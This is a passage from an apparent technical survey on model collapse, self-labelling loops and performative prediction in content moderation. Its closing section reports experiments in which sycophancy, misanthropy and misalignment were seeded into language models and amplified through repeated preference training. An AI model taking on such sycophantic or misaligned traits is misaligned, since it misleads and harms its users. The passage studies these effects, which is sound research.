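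Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't undo it. The ceiling on error is still 64% above the error of the first model, which learned only from human labels. In a purely recursive loop, a developer would do better to stop after the first generation. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly concludes that accumulating synthetic data leaves the final generative model worse than one trained only on real data.

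### Why a small synthetic share can still do harm

A result from later the same year seems to contradict this. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, mixed real and synthetic data once and asked what happens as the total amount of data grows. In their model the inputs are the same in both parts, but a wrong rule labels the synthetic part. If h is the share of real data, n the number of examples and d the number of dimensions, the error for large n is approximately

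error = σ² · d / n + (1 − h)² · c²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic labels and the true ones. More data shrinks the term on the left but not the one on the right, so the error levels off above zero. The paper calls this strong model collapse and says it can occur when only 1% of the data is synthetic.

The formula also implies that 1% synthetic data would do little harm. With σ and c both equal to 1, the floor is 0.0001, and a model with 300 dimensions would need about 3 million examples before the ordinary error from limited data fell to that level. If half the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.25, which the ordinary error reaches at 1,200 examples.

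Dohmatob and colleagues saw the same levelling off in small neural networks trained on handwritten digits. They also tested language models trained on simple stories, where the synthetic text was good. Models trained with moderate amounts of this text improved more slowly as data was added, and the researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually.

The two results can both hold because an error can stay below a ceiling forever without reaching zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the size of each batch and ask whether the error grows without limit over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues consider a single mixture and ask whether the error falls to zero as data increases. The two models also treat the quality of the synthetic labels differently. With accumulation, a larger batch gives a better first model and therefore better synthetic labels, whereas in Dohmatob and colleagues'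 model c² stays fixed no matter how much data there is.

Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) applies several published definitions to this same regression. Replacement counts as collapse if the term means an error that grows without limit, but not if it means a loss of variance. Accumulation counts under one definition and not under others. For a category, it is more useful to ask how far and how quickly the boundary moves.

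### Fresh data in every generation

None of these loops receives new human data after the start. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a loop that does. Each generation adds a batch that mixes real samples with samples from the current model, and the next model trains on the whole pool, which doesn't mark which samples are real. The data follow a bell curve in any number of dimensions, and the model estimates its mean and spread.

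They found an exact condition for the estimates to converge to the truth. For each generation t, take the fraction of the whole pool that consists of real samples added in that generation. The estimates converge if these fractions add up to infinity, and otherwise they do not. With batches of equal size, this means

h(1)/1 + h(2)/2 + h(3)/3 + … = ∞

where h(t) is the real share of batch t. Any constant share satisfies the condition, even 1%. So does a share that falls as slowly as 1/log t, but one that falls like 1/√t does not.

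However, convergence can be extremely slow. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved a convergence guarantee for a much wider range of data and models. If a model's error would normally fall as 1/√n with n real examples, then over t generations of the contaminated loop it falls at least as fast as t^(−h), provided the share of real data, h, is below one half. At that minimum rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many generations when h is 0.25 and 1,024 times as many when h is 0.1. With h at 0.1, ten generations reduce the error by only about a fifth. Turgeman and Tirer likewise found that convergence of the mean slows once generated samples make up more than half of each batch.

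*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible. This is true of a closed loop, where nothing can bring back a lost kind of message, but if the loop receives fresh data, a lost kind returns as soon as someone supplies an example of it.

These guarantees have two limits that matter for categories. First, they cover convergence only to whatever the fresh data represent. Wang, Niu and Li also proved that if the real samples are biased and nobody corrects this, the model learns the bias. In a labelling loop, the boundary would therefore converge to that of the people who supply the labels, even if they misread the policy. Second, the guarantees apply to models that would get the answer right if trained on enough correct data. The cautious learner of the previous section is not such a model if its lean persists, because it places its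 boundary a little too low in every generation.

### From generated text to generated labels

A labelling loop that uses real messages in every generation keeps rare kinds of message in its inputs, but it can still lose the uncertainty about how to label them. Suppose people would call one kind of message harmful 60% of the time, each batch contains 50 such messages, and the model can't tell them apart. It labels them at random in the proportions it learned, and its successor learns from those 50 labels alone. The expected share of "harmful" labels stays at 60%, but the actual share typically shifts by about 7 percentage points in the first generation. Once the share reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there in all later generations.

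Veiled threats vanished from generated text by the same process. The loop ends at "always harmful" with probability 60% and at "never harmful" with probability 40%, after about 67 generations on average. Soft labels would prevent this, because the model could pass on the 60% directly.

The risk is greater if a model also writes the messages. Rare, ambiguous messages often show where a boundary lies. If the generated messages include no examples with scores between 0.50 and 0.70, a boundary anywhere in that range fits all the labels, and the learner's inductive bias determines where it goes. A developer could check the training data and find no wrong labels.

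The regression results apply to labels more directly than the experiments with stories and faces do, because in the theory of both Gerstgrasser and Dohmatob the inputs keep the same distribution and only the labels become wrong. But the ceiling of 1.64 depends on the errors being random. In the accumulating loop, the error from generation i has a weight of 1/i. Random errors partly cancel, so their squares add up to a limited total. Errors in the same direction add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Accumulation therefore greatly slows the growth of a consistent bias but doesn't stop it.

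### How far a loop with human labels can drift

Taori and Hashimoto found a limit that does cover a persistent lean, provided that people keep adding labels. Their data-feedback procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model on an initial set of human-labelled examples.
2. Collect m new examples labelled by people and k new examples labelled by the current model.
3. Add both to all the earlier data.
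4. Train a new model on the whole pool, and return to step 2.

They track a single number, such as the share of photographs that the model labels "nurse", and compare it with the share in the original human labels. The result depends on a property of the training method that they call consistent calibration. A method has this property, with error δ, if the models it produces match this share in their training data to within δ on average, whatever labels those data carry. If δ does not grow as the dataset grows, then after any number of rounds

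distance from the human labels ≤ (m + k)/m · δ

Since m/(m + k) is the human share h, the limit is δ/h. The total drift is at most twice the calibration error if people supply half of the new labels, and at most five times the error if they supply a fifth.

The size of δ depends on how the model turns its uncertainty into labels. In the earlier example of healthcare workers, a model that always picks the likelier label raises the share of "nurse" from 67% to 100%, so δ is 33 percentage points. With a human share of a fifth, the limit is 167 points, which is too large to rule out any amount of drift. The human labels still keep the training data from becoming 100% "nurse". Each new batch is 93% "nurse" (a fifth of it at 67% and the rest at 100%), so the pool approaches 93%. A model that instead samples labels in the proportions it learned has a δ near zero.

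Some neural networks that fit their training labels perfectly behave like samplers: on groups of images they can't separate, their predictions reproduce the mix of labels in the training data. Classifiers normally pick the most likely label instead, which would seem to make them unstable. Taori and Hashimoto used the sampling behaviour, known as distributional generalization, to predict which of three loops would stay stable.

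The researchers took small images in ten classes and made half of them dogs. They started with 50,000 images, using the dataset's own labels as the human labels, and added 5,000 images per round for 90 rounds. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points and accuracy improved by 1.6%. When it supplied half, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy improved by 2.4%. A developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the drift. The drift stayed well below the theoretical limit because calibration improved as the dataset grew. It was larger and closer to the limit when the researchers trained every model on only 50,000 images drawn from the pool.

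In the earlier experiment on photographs of activities such as cooking, the first model already predicted "female" 20 points too often. With δ that large, the theoretical limit is above 100% whether the human share is 20% or 50%, so it doesn't rule out any amount of drift. Raising the human share from 20% to 50% made little difference, lowering the final model's predictions of "female" from 97% to 95%. In activities where most people in the photographs were men, the same loop moved the boundary the other way, and predictions of "male" became more frequent.

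**Toxic text.** The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences, with the model writing 80% of the new completions. According to a separate classifier, 23% of completions in the original data were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. After 13 rounds, the figure was still 14.5% when the model sampled its text, and 11.5% when it used beam search. The researchers measured repetition by counting quotation marks, which rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase in repetition with beam search exceeded the theoretical limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model only, which can understate it, and a language model that uses beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

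They also tested the explanation by training the language model for five times as long, so that it fitted its training text much more closely and behaved more like a sampler. With beam search, the final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. This supports the explanation, but longer training is a poor remedy because the model's perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599.

When a model always picks the most likely label, each group of cases it cannot tell apart shifts towards the label that is already more common in that group. For example, the harmful category loses borderline insults if most of them are labelled "acceptable" in the training data, and gains them if most are labelled "harmful".

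The limit also assumes that the distribution of inputs stays the same. Taori and Hashimoto consider this plausible for photographs, since an image tagger is unlikely to change which pictures people take. It is less plausible for moderation, where people may reword messages to avoid a filter. The study of performative prediction covers such cases.

### The threshold example with a human share

The same reasoning gives a simple forecast for the threshold example. People place the boundary at c(0) = 0.60 and supply a share h of each generation's labels. The previous model supplies the rest, and the successor places its boundary between the two in proportion to these shares, then lowers it by a lean s:

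c(t+1) = h · c(0) + (1 − h) · c(t) − s

The boundary settles at c(0) − s/h, where the pull of the human labels equals the lean. With s = 0.02, it settles at 0.56 if 50% of the labels are human and at 0.40 if 10% are. If the human share is below about 3%, the boundary eventually passes zero and the category collapses.

The total drift, s/h, has the same form as Taori and Hashimoto's limit, δ/h. Their limit is a maximum, which a loop reaches only if every model errs by the full δ in the same direction. The threshold calculation assumes that this happens. Halving the lean reduces both the total drift and the limit as much as doubling the human share does, and may cost less.

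The equation describes a loop in which new data replaces the old. If the developer instead starts with one batch of human labels and adds a batch of the same size each generation, the boundary approaches the same end point much more slowly. The table compares the two methods for a lean of 0.02 that more data does not remove.

| Human share of new labels | Old data | After 10 generations | After 100 | End point |
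|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | replaced | 0.40 | collapsed | collapse |
| 0% | kept | 0.54 | 0.50 | collapse, very slowly |
| 10% | replaced | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | kept | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 50% | replaced | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 50% | kept | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Over ten generations, keeping the old data protects the boundary better than a 10% share of fresh human labels does. Over very long runs, only the fresh labels limit how far the boundary drifts, but few pipelines will run for thousands of generations under the same policy. If the developer changes the policy, the old labels also pull the model back towards the previous version, an effect not included in the table.

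Self-reinforcing drift needs a minimum human share. Suppose that without new human labels each generation would multiply the existing gap by g before adding its lean. With human labels, the multiplier is g · (1 − h), and the gap stays limited only if this is below 1, so that

h > 1 − 1/g

To prevent collapse, people must supply more than 17% of the labels when the multiplier g is 1.2, and more than half when g is 2. In the previous section, a multiplier of 1.2 made the category collapse in the eleventh generation. If people supplied 10% of the labels, that would only delay the collapse to the sixteenth generation. If they supplied 25%, the boundary would stop at 0.40.

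### When the model outvotes people

The equation assumes that a successor averages the boundaries of its two teachers. This is reasonable for a model that fits numerical scores, but not for one that fits yes-or-no labels with a sharp threshold. Suppose the current model flags everything above 0.50, while people flag everything above 0.60. Messages that score 0.55 then get conflicting labels. If the model supplies 80% of the labels, a successor that minimises its errors on the training data will flag these messages, and the human labels will have no effect on the boundary. If people supply more than half, the boundary returns to 0.60 at once, apart from the lean.

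Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, proved that human labels can fail in this way to correct a model's mistake even when the loop keeps all its data. In their example, nearly all messages are clearly on one side of the boundary, and a rare borderline kind makes up 1/n of them, where n is the batch size. If n is large, the first batch has a 37% chance of containing no borderline message. The first model then has no example of that kind to learn from and may label it wrongly. Each later borderline message gets either a correct human label or the model's wrong one, and the mistake persists as long as the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones.

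The lead of the wrong labels over the correct ones follows a random walk. If people supply more than half of the labels, the correct labels eventually overtake the wrong ones. If people supply a smaller share h, the wrong labels stay ahead forever with probability 1 − 2h, which is 60% when h is 20%. The proof assumes that the human labels are all correct, so with real labellers the wrong labels would be more likely to stay ahead.

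This error stays the same size, so it is inherited. It is easy to miss because the borderline kind is so rare that overall accuracy hardly changes.

Preventing drift here depends on the share of disputed cases that people label. With 100 human labels for a batch of 1,000 messages, a developer who chose messages at random would supply about a tenth of the labels between 0.50 and 0.60. If the developer used all 100 in that range, people would decide where the boundary goes, but the developer must first know which range is in dispute. Choosing the messages the model is least certain about works while its boundary is still close to the right one. After a large drift, the model may be confident about the cases it gets wrong.

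### Substitutes for fresh labels

People can also correct a loop without labelling messages themselves, if another source of information can be used to check the model's output. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) studied a loop for training language models on tasks such as mathematics problems.

1. The current model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A checker keeps the correct ones.
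3. An outside source, the weak labeller, answers the problems for which the model had no correct answer. At least a fraction β of these answers must be right, but nobody needs to know which.
4. The next model trains on all the data so far.

The loop converges to a model that answers almost every problem correctly, however small β is. For example, if the weak labeller is right 10% of the time, the theorem guarantees 95% correct answers after 58 rounds, provided the model writes about 170 answers to each of 7,000 problems in every round. This works because problems leave the weak labeller's list once the model can solve them, so it labels only those that remain. The theorem assumes that the model can fit its training data perfectly and that the checker never errs.

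The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for five rounds on school mathematics problems. The share of new problems it solved fell from 21.9% to 15.3% when it trained on its own unchecked answers, but rose to 37.1% with the checker alone and to 44.6% with both the checker and the weak labeller. On programming problems the checker again prevented the decline, but adding the weak labeller raised the share solved only from 32.0% to 32.8%. The weak labeller was also a Gemma model, and the researchers sorted its answers using the known solutions, so the information from outside the loop came from the answer key.

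A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but a harm category has no answer key. A checker that could decide whether a veiled threat counts as harmful would already contain the boundary that the loop is supposed to learn. If the checker's boundary is at 0.50, the loop will converge to 0.50 and every internal check will pass. Checkers can help with the factual parts of a policy, such as whether a message contains a home address, but the parts that call for judgment still need people or a written policy that the checker interprets consistently.

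Other methods get more out of each human label, but they also require some information in advance. Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a way to learn from a pool of labels without knowing which ones are human. Any label that differs from the previous model's prediction must have come from a person. By collecting these disagreements, the learner can find where the previous model was wrong, even if people supply only a small share of the labels. The method requires the previous model's predictions and the proportion of machine-made labels. It is most useful for data collected from elsewhere, since a company that runs its own pipeline can record where each label came from.

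Developers can also use a small set of human labels to adjust a model after training. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, considered a developer who has a trained model but none of its training data. The developer trains a successor on the model's labels for fresh inputs, then combines the predictions of the two. With the right weights, the combination almost always predicts better than the original model, even when the successor alone does worse. But the developer can't find those weights from the models' predictions and unlabelled inputs, however many there are. A small, independent set of human-labelled examples is enough to estimate the weights, because they depend on only one number.

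## Theory of deployed categories that change the cases they judge

In the loops described so far, the model doesn't affect what kinds of messages arrive. A deployed content filter does, because it removes some posts and gives people a reason to write others. The next filter then trains on posts that the current one helped to shape. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a deployed model's predictions change the data that developers later train it on. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a promise is a "performative utterance" because saying the words makes the promise.

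Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed the mathematical theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes a default more likely.

### When retraining settles

Standard machine learning assumes that cases and their correct outcomes come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that arises after a developer deploys a model with parameters θ. Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining, which the theory describes as repeated risk minimization:

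θ(next) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ(now))

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance by its squared distance from the outcome. Whether retraining settles depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity of the map, is the most that the distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The theory measures this shift by the least average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
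- β, the smoothness of the loss, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is its minimum curvature. A loss shaped like a steep bowl has a large γ, and its lowest point is hard to shift.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

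To see why, suppose the developer changes the model by one unit. The data then move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Given the curvature γ, this moves the best model by at most εβ/γ units. If that is less than 1, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the changes shrink toward zero. With stronger feedback, the data can move further than the model just did, so retraining may never converge.

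Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions is missing. Without strong convexity, for example, the model can jump between two extremes forever, however weak the feedback is. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex, so the theorem does not cover most classifiers now in use.

### A worked case

Suppose a platform predicts how many complaints a kind of post will draw each week, in thousands, and attaches more prominent warnings when the prediction is higher. The posts would draw 300 complaints without any warning, and the warnings prompt e more for every complaint predicted. After retraining,

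next estimate = 0.3 + e × current estimate

With squared error, γ/β equals 1, so for positive feedback the condition for convergence is e < 1. The table starts from an estimate of zero.

| e | Next five estimates | End point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.53, 0.56, 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.30, 0.57, 0.81, 1.03, 1.23 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90, 1.20, 1.50 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.30, 0.66, 1.09, 1.61, 2.23 | none |

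Here e is the multiplier called a in the earlier equation for the gap, so the drift is additive when e is 1 and self-reinforcing when e is 1.2. An estimated share can't grow without limit, but it could reach 100%, where the category collapses.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the same equation and shows how to measure the feedback from three successive estimates. In the first row, the estimate rises by 0.15 and then by 0.075. The ratio of the two changes is 0.5, which is e, and 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.30 gives the 0.3 that does not depend on the model. A developer could use this to tell self-reinforcing drift from additive drift, provided that nothing else changes between rounds. This condition is hard to meet, because people also change how they write for reasons unrelated to the filter. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data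 that shift both in response to the model and for unrelated reasons.

Feedback can also be negative. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. This could happen if moderators watched only the discussions that a model rated at least 50% likely to turn abusive and always prevented abuse in them, while every unwatched discussion turned abusive. Each retraining would then reverse the prediction, and the model would never settle. The hard cut-off causes this, because a tiny change in the prediction near one half can reverse the outcome, so no finite ε describes the map. Content filters normally use cut-offs too.

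### Stable and optimal models

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all possible models when each is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25, and its prediction of 75% matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model has θ = 0.33. It predicts 83% although the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188. The error is lower because the overconfident prediction makes the coin more biased,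 and therefore easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning, which fits a model to current data, from steering, which changes the data to make it easier to predict. A filter could lower its error by steering if it drove away everyone who writes ambiguous posts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak. However, the definitions of stable and optimal don't refer to the written policy or to anyone's judgment of what the category should contain.

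A stable model can therefore have a bad category. Suppose that without warnings, mild insults would draw 300 complaints and veiled threats would draw 400. Suppose also that warnings affect complaints about insults more, with e at 0.5 for insults and 0.2 for threats. The stable estimates are then 600 for insults and 500 for threats. A platform that restricts any kind of post expected to draw more than 550 complaints would restrict the insults but not the threats, and its complaint figures would match the model's predictions exactly.

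Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

### Flagged posts disappear

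The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates feedback loops by whether decisions change the mix of groups in the data, the characteristics of individuals, or the data that developers use for training. A content filter, such as the earlier one that flags every post with a harmfulness score of 0.60 or more, can cause all three changes.

When the platform removes flagged posts, it changes which cases remain but not their correct labels. Hardt proved that changing how often each kind of case appears does not change the best predictor, as long as every kind still appears and the model can judge each kind separately. If the filter catches half of all veiled threats, the next model can still learn from the other half that veiled threats are harmful.

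If the platform removes every post above 0.60 and the next model trains only on the posts that remain, it has no harmful examples to learn from. It can fit its data by flagging nothing, so the harmful category contracts or collapses. Harmful posts then reappear on the platform, and the following generation learns to flag them again. Keeping the old training data would prevent this alternation.

The category expands instead if the developer sets the cut-off to flag a fixed share of posts. If scores are spread evenly, the original filter flags the top 40%. Once those posts are gone, the top 40% of the remainder starts at a score of 0.36, and repeating the step lowers the cut-off to about 0.22. People in laboratory experiments also widen some categories when clear examples become rare.

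### Writers adapt

Writers who learn what the filter flags may disguise their posts. Perdomo and colleagues treat disguise as a change in a case's features that doesn't change its true outcome. Suppose people who write veiled threats reword them so that they score 0.55 instead of 0.65. Human labelers still call these posts harmful, so retraining on human labels lowers the boundary to 0.55. The filter now also flags a mild insult that scores 0.55. The category has expanded on the filter's scale although nobody's idea of a threat has changed, and it can expand again if writers find new wordings. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) treats moderation as a game of this kind, in which the platform must balance social distortion against freedom of speech.

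Other writers may tone down what they say, which changes both the cases and their correct labels. Human labels would then give no reason to move the category's boundary, but labels from the current model can push the boundary inward and shrink the category.

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, analysed such a loop for decisions such as college admission. Applicants change their features to meet the latest model's cut-off, and the changes make them more likely to be truly qualified. In each round the developer adds a few human labels and many model labels to all the earlier data. Many applicants move just past the cut-off, and the model labels them all qualified although some are not. The training data therefore contain too many positive labels, and the next model accepts more applicants.

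Xie and Zhang proved that the acceptance rate rises in every round, and that it approaches 100% if the ratio of human to model labels is low enough. In simulations with 100 human and 2,000 model labels per round, acceptance kept rising over 15 rounds. The share of applicants who were qualified fell after the first round, because applicants have less reason to improve when the model accepts more of them. For a content filter, accepting a case means letting a post through, so the corresponding drift would shrink the harmful category.

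The loop became stable when the model sampled each label from its estimated probabilities, as Taori and Hashimoto's bound would suggest. The model then labels a post just past the cut-off as acceptable only some of the time.

### People review only flagged posts

Platforms often ask people to check only the posts that a filter flags. This leaves the posts unchanged but determines which of them receive human labels, a problem that researchers call selective labels. If the filter's boundary drops from 0.60 to 0.58, reviewers see the additional flagged posts and correct the mistake. If it rises to 0.62, nobody reviews the posts it now misses. When the developer treats unreviewed posts as acceptable, reviewers correct errors that widen the category but not errors that narrow it, so the category tends to shrink.

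Leaving unreviewed posts out of the training data can have the opposite effect. If reviewers confirm nine in ten flagged posts, 90% of the training examples are harmful. The Qwen developers saw the unsafe category shrink when a larger share of examples were safe, so too few safe examples might expand it.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that training only on the selected cases can produce a model as far as possible from the one that complete labels would give, even if nobody reacts to the model. In a version of their example adapted to a content filter, all the posts are harmful, 10% with slurs and 90% with veiled threats. The model has one weight, which raises the harmfulness score of slurs and lowers that of threats by the same amount. With labels for every post, the best weight is zero, and the filter flags both kinds. But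 if the first model scores slurs even slightly higher, the filter flags only slurs. Reviewers see only the flagged posts, so they never find a mistake, and retraining on their labels pushes the weight to its maximum. The model then treats threats as almost certainly acceptable.

Reviewing more flagged posts finds more of the harmful ones, but the workload rises quickly. *NaijaHate* (2024) estimated that moderators on Nigerian Twitter would have to review 10% of posts to find 76% of the hateful ones. At about 920,000 posts a day, that is about 92,000 reviews a day.

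Valdrighi and colleagues proposed estimating a range of plausible labels for each unlabelled case from similar labelled ones, and training the model to do well even near the worst end of that range. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this came closer to the stable model with complete labels than any alternative they tested. A method that reused data from earlier deployments did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants alone, so keeping old data doesn't solve the problem. Their method requires an estimate of how quickly labels can change between similar cases, which can't be obtained from the selected cases. A small random sample of the unselected cases can help, which for a filter means reviewing some of the posts it let through.

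### When the model also supplies the outcome

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat loops that train models on earlier models' outputs as a special case of performative prediction. The main difference from the standard theory is that an AI labeller can supply both the prediction and the outcome that confirms it. In the standard theory, outcomes come from the world. A bank's prediction can influence whether a borrower repays, for example, but the bank can't decide the outcome itself.

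The worked case shows what this removes. Suppose people would call 60% of some kind of message harmful, and they supply half of the labels in each generation. The previous model supplies the other half. Then

next share = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × current share = 0.3 + 0.5 × current share

This is the same equation as before, and the share settles at 0.6, the human judgment. Without human labels, the 0.3 term disappears, e becomes 1, and the next share equals the current one.

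The convergence theorem then no longer applies, because it requires e to be below 1. A model is stable whether it calls 20% or 60% of these messages harmful. Slips therefore accumulate, as they did in the threshold example without human labels.

The loss also comes to measure disagreement with the model's own labels instead of error about the world. If the model assigns the label at random with probability p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Models that always give the same answer are therefore optimal by the theory's definition, so a developer who searched for the lowest loss after deployment would favor models whose category has collapsed.

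A penalty on large predictions can control strong feedback, but only if some outside signal remains. Hardt's formula with a penalty δ is

next estimate = (0.3 + e × current estimate) / (1 + δ)

With e at 1.2 and δ at 0.5, the estimate settles at 1.0 instead of growing forever. This level depends on the penalty, but if the feedback is equally strong for every kind of post, the estimates rank the kinds in the same order as the outside signal. A filter could therefore rank posts correctly while people still had to set its cut-off. With no outside signal and e equal to 1, the same penalty shrinks every estimate to zero.

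### Loops that combine both kinds of feedback

Human choices may not prevent drift if people's preferences follow the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a model offers several outputs, users pick the one they prefer, and the next model trains on their choices, while users' preferences move towards the model's average output. When all the training data come from these choices, the loop has many possible end points, and at each one the model produces only one kind of output. A kind with a large enough head start takes over. Adding enough data from a fixed outside source in every round makes the loop end at the same point wherever it starts.

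For a moderation system, this suggests that even labels supplied entirely by people can fail to prevent drift if the reviewers' idea of harm shifts with what the filter shows them. Human labels protect a category's boundary only if they are independent of the model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies the related case of several models that influence one another's training data.

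In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a loop that combined changing cases with model-written data. They fine-tuned language models to continue news articles, then trained each successor on its predecessor's continuations. To simulate users leaving a service that suits them poorly, they reduced the share of left-leaning articles in each generation. They set this decline in advance, so it did not depend on what the model wrote.

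With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning rose from 56% to 71% over three further generations. When the researchers made the same change in the mix but trained on real articles, the share rose only to 60%. The changing mix therefore accounts for about 4 percentage points of the rise, and training on the model's own text for about 11 more. When the researchers started each generation from the original model instead of the previous generation, the changing mix made little difference to the bias.

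The successive increases with model-written text were 7.4, 4.9 and 3.2 points, each about two-thirds of the one before. In the worked case, that ratio would correspond to an e of about 0.66 and an end point near 78%. Three increases are too few to establish a pattern, particularly because the mix of articles was also changing, but they show no sign of self-reinforcing drift.

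## Experiments that train models on their predecessors' outputs and judgments

In theory, a training loop can copy an error, add to it or multiply it. Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000 language models to test which happens to personality traits and beliefs, and found that these mostly stayed the same or faded. They call repeated fine-tuning "idempotent", a mathematical term meaning that repeating an operation has no further effect. The main exception was a form of preference training in which each model continued from its predecessor's weights.

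### Seven traits and three training methods

Roe and colleagues began each run by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples of one trait. The seven traits were a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA stock, and misalignment, which they taught with examples of risky financial advice. Starting with this seed model, each model produced the training data for the next in a round called a cycle.

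| Method | What each model learns from | Where each cycle starts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Its predecessor's answers to requests for advice | Original model |
| Document fine-tuning | Documents its predecessor wrote | Original model |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs in which its predecessor's answer counts as better than the original model's | Predecessor |

For each trait, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The 15-point test for amplification, described earlier, requires only one high score from the fourth cycle onwards, so it can include runs in which the trait rose and then fell back.

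The document experiments covered three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, each model was trained on 30 documents. With 50 documents, the trait held steady or faded.

Supervised fine-tuning was just as erratic with small datasets. The lucky trait grew when the seed model was trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made the copying more faithful. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in longer runs the trait persisted as an inherited error for at least 20 cycles.

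The researchers also repeated the amplified fine-tuning runs with new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait, and 36 of those 43 concerned hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model too, only 1 of 170 did. The second figure may understate how often amplification occurs, because many retrained seed models had hardly any of the trait to amplify. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, so a slightly different training run could fail to produce the trait at all.

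### Why restarting matters

Continual preference training reliably amplified some traits. The lucky trait grew in every run of the main experiment that used at least 80 pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, but its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

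The training rule helps explain the difference. Direct preference optimization raises the probability of the preferred answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. At the start of a cycle, its average push on the model is proportional to

A(preferred) − A(rejected)

where A is the average direction in which the model would move if training made those answers more likely. For answers that the model itself produced, A is roughly zero. Making one answer more likely makes the others less likely, and these changes cancel when the answers occur in the model's own proportions.

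In the continual version, the preferred answers come from the model about to be trained, so the first term vanishes. The remaining term pushes the model away from the original model's answers, and each cycle starts where the last one ended. The method also penalizes a model for moving far from a reference model, but the reference is the model at the start of the current cycle, so movement in earlier cycles is not penalized.

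When each cycle restarts from the original model, the rejected answers come from the model about to be trained, so the second term vanishes instead. The remaining term pushes the successor towards its predecessor's answers, making it a copy, often an incomplete one. Suppose one cycle can move a trait by at most 10 points. After five cycles, a chain that restarts is within 10 points of the original model, while a continual chain can be 50 points away.

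Roe and colleagues also trained a single model repeatedly on its own documents without any restart and found no amplification, so continuing from the predecessor's weights is not enough to cause it. Hopelessness amplified about as often under continual fine-tuning as with restarts. Imitating its own output doesn't push a model consistently in any direction, but training on a preference can. Amplification was also reliable when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, which likewise had slightly less of the trait.

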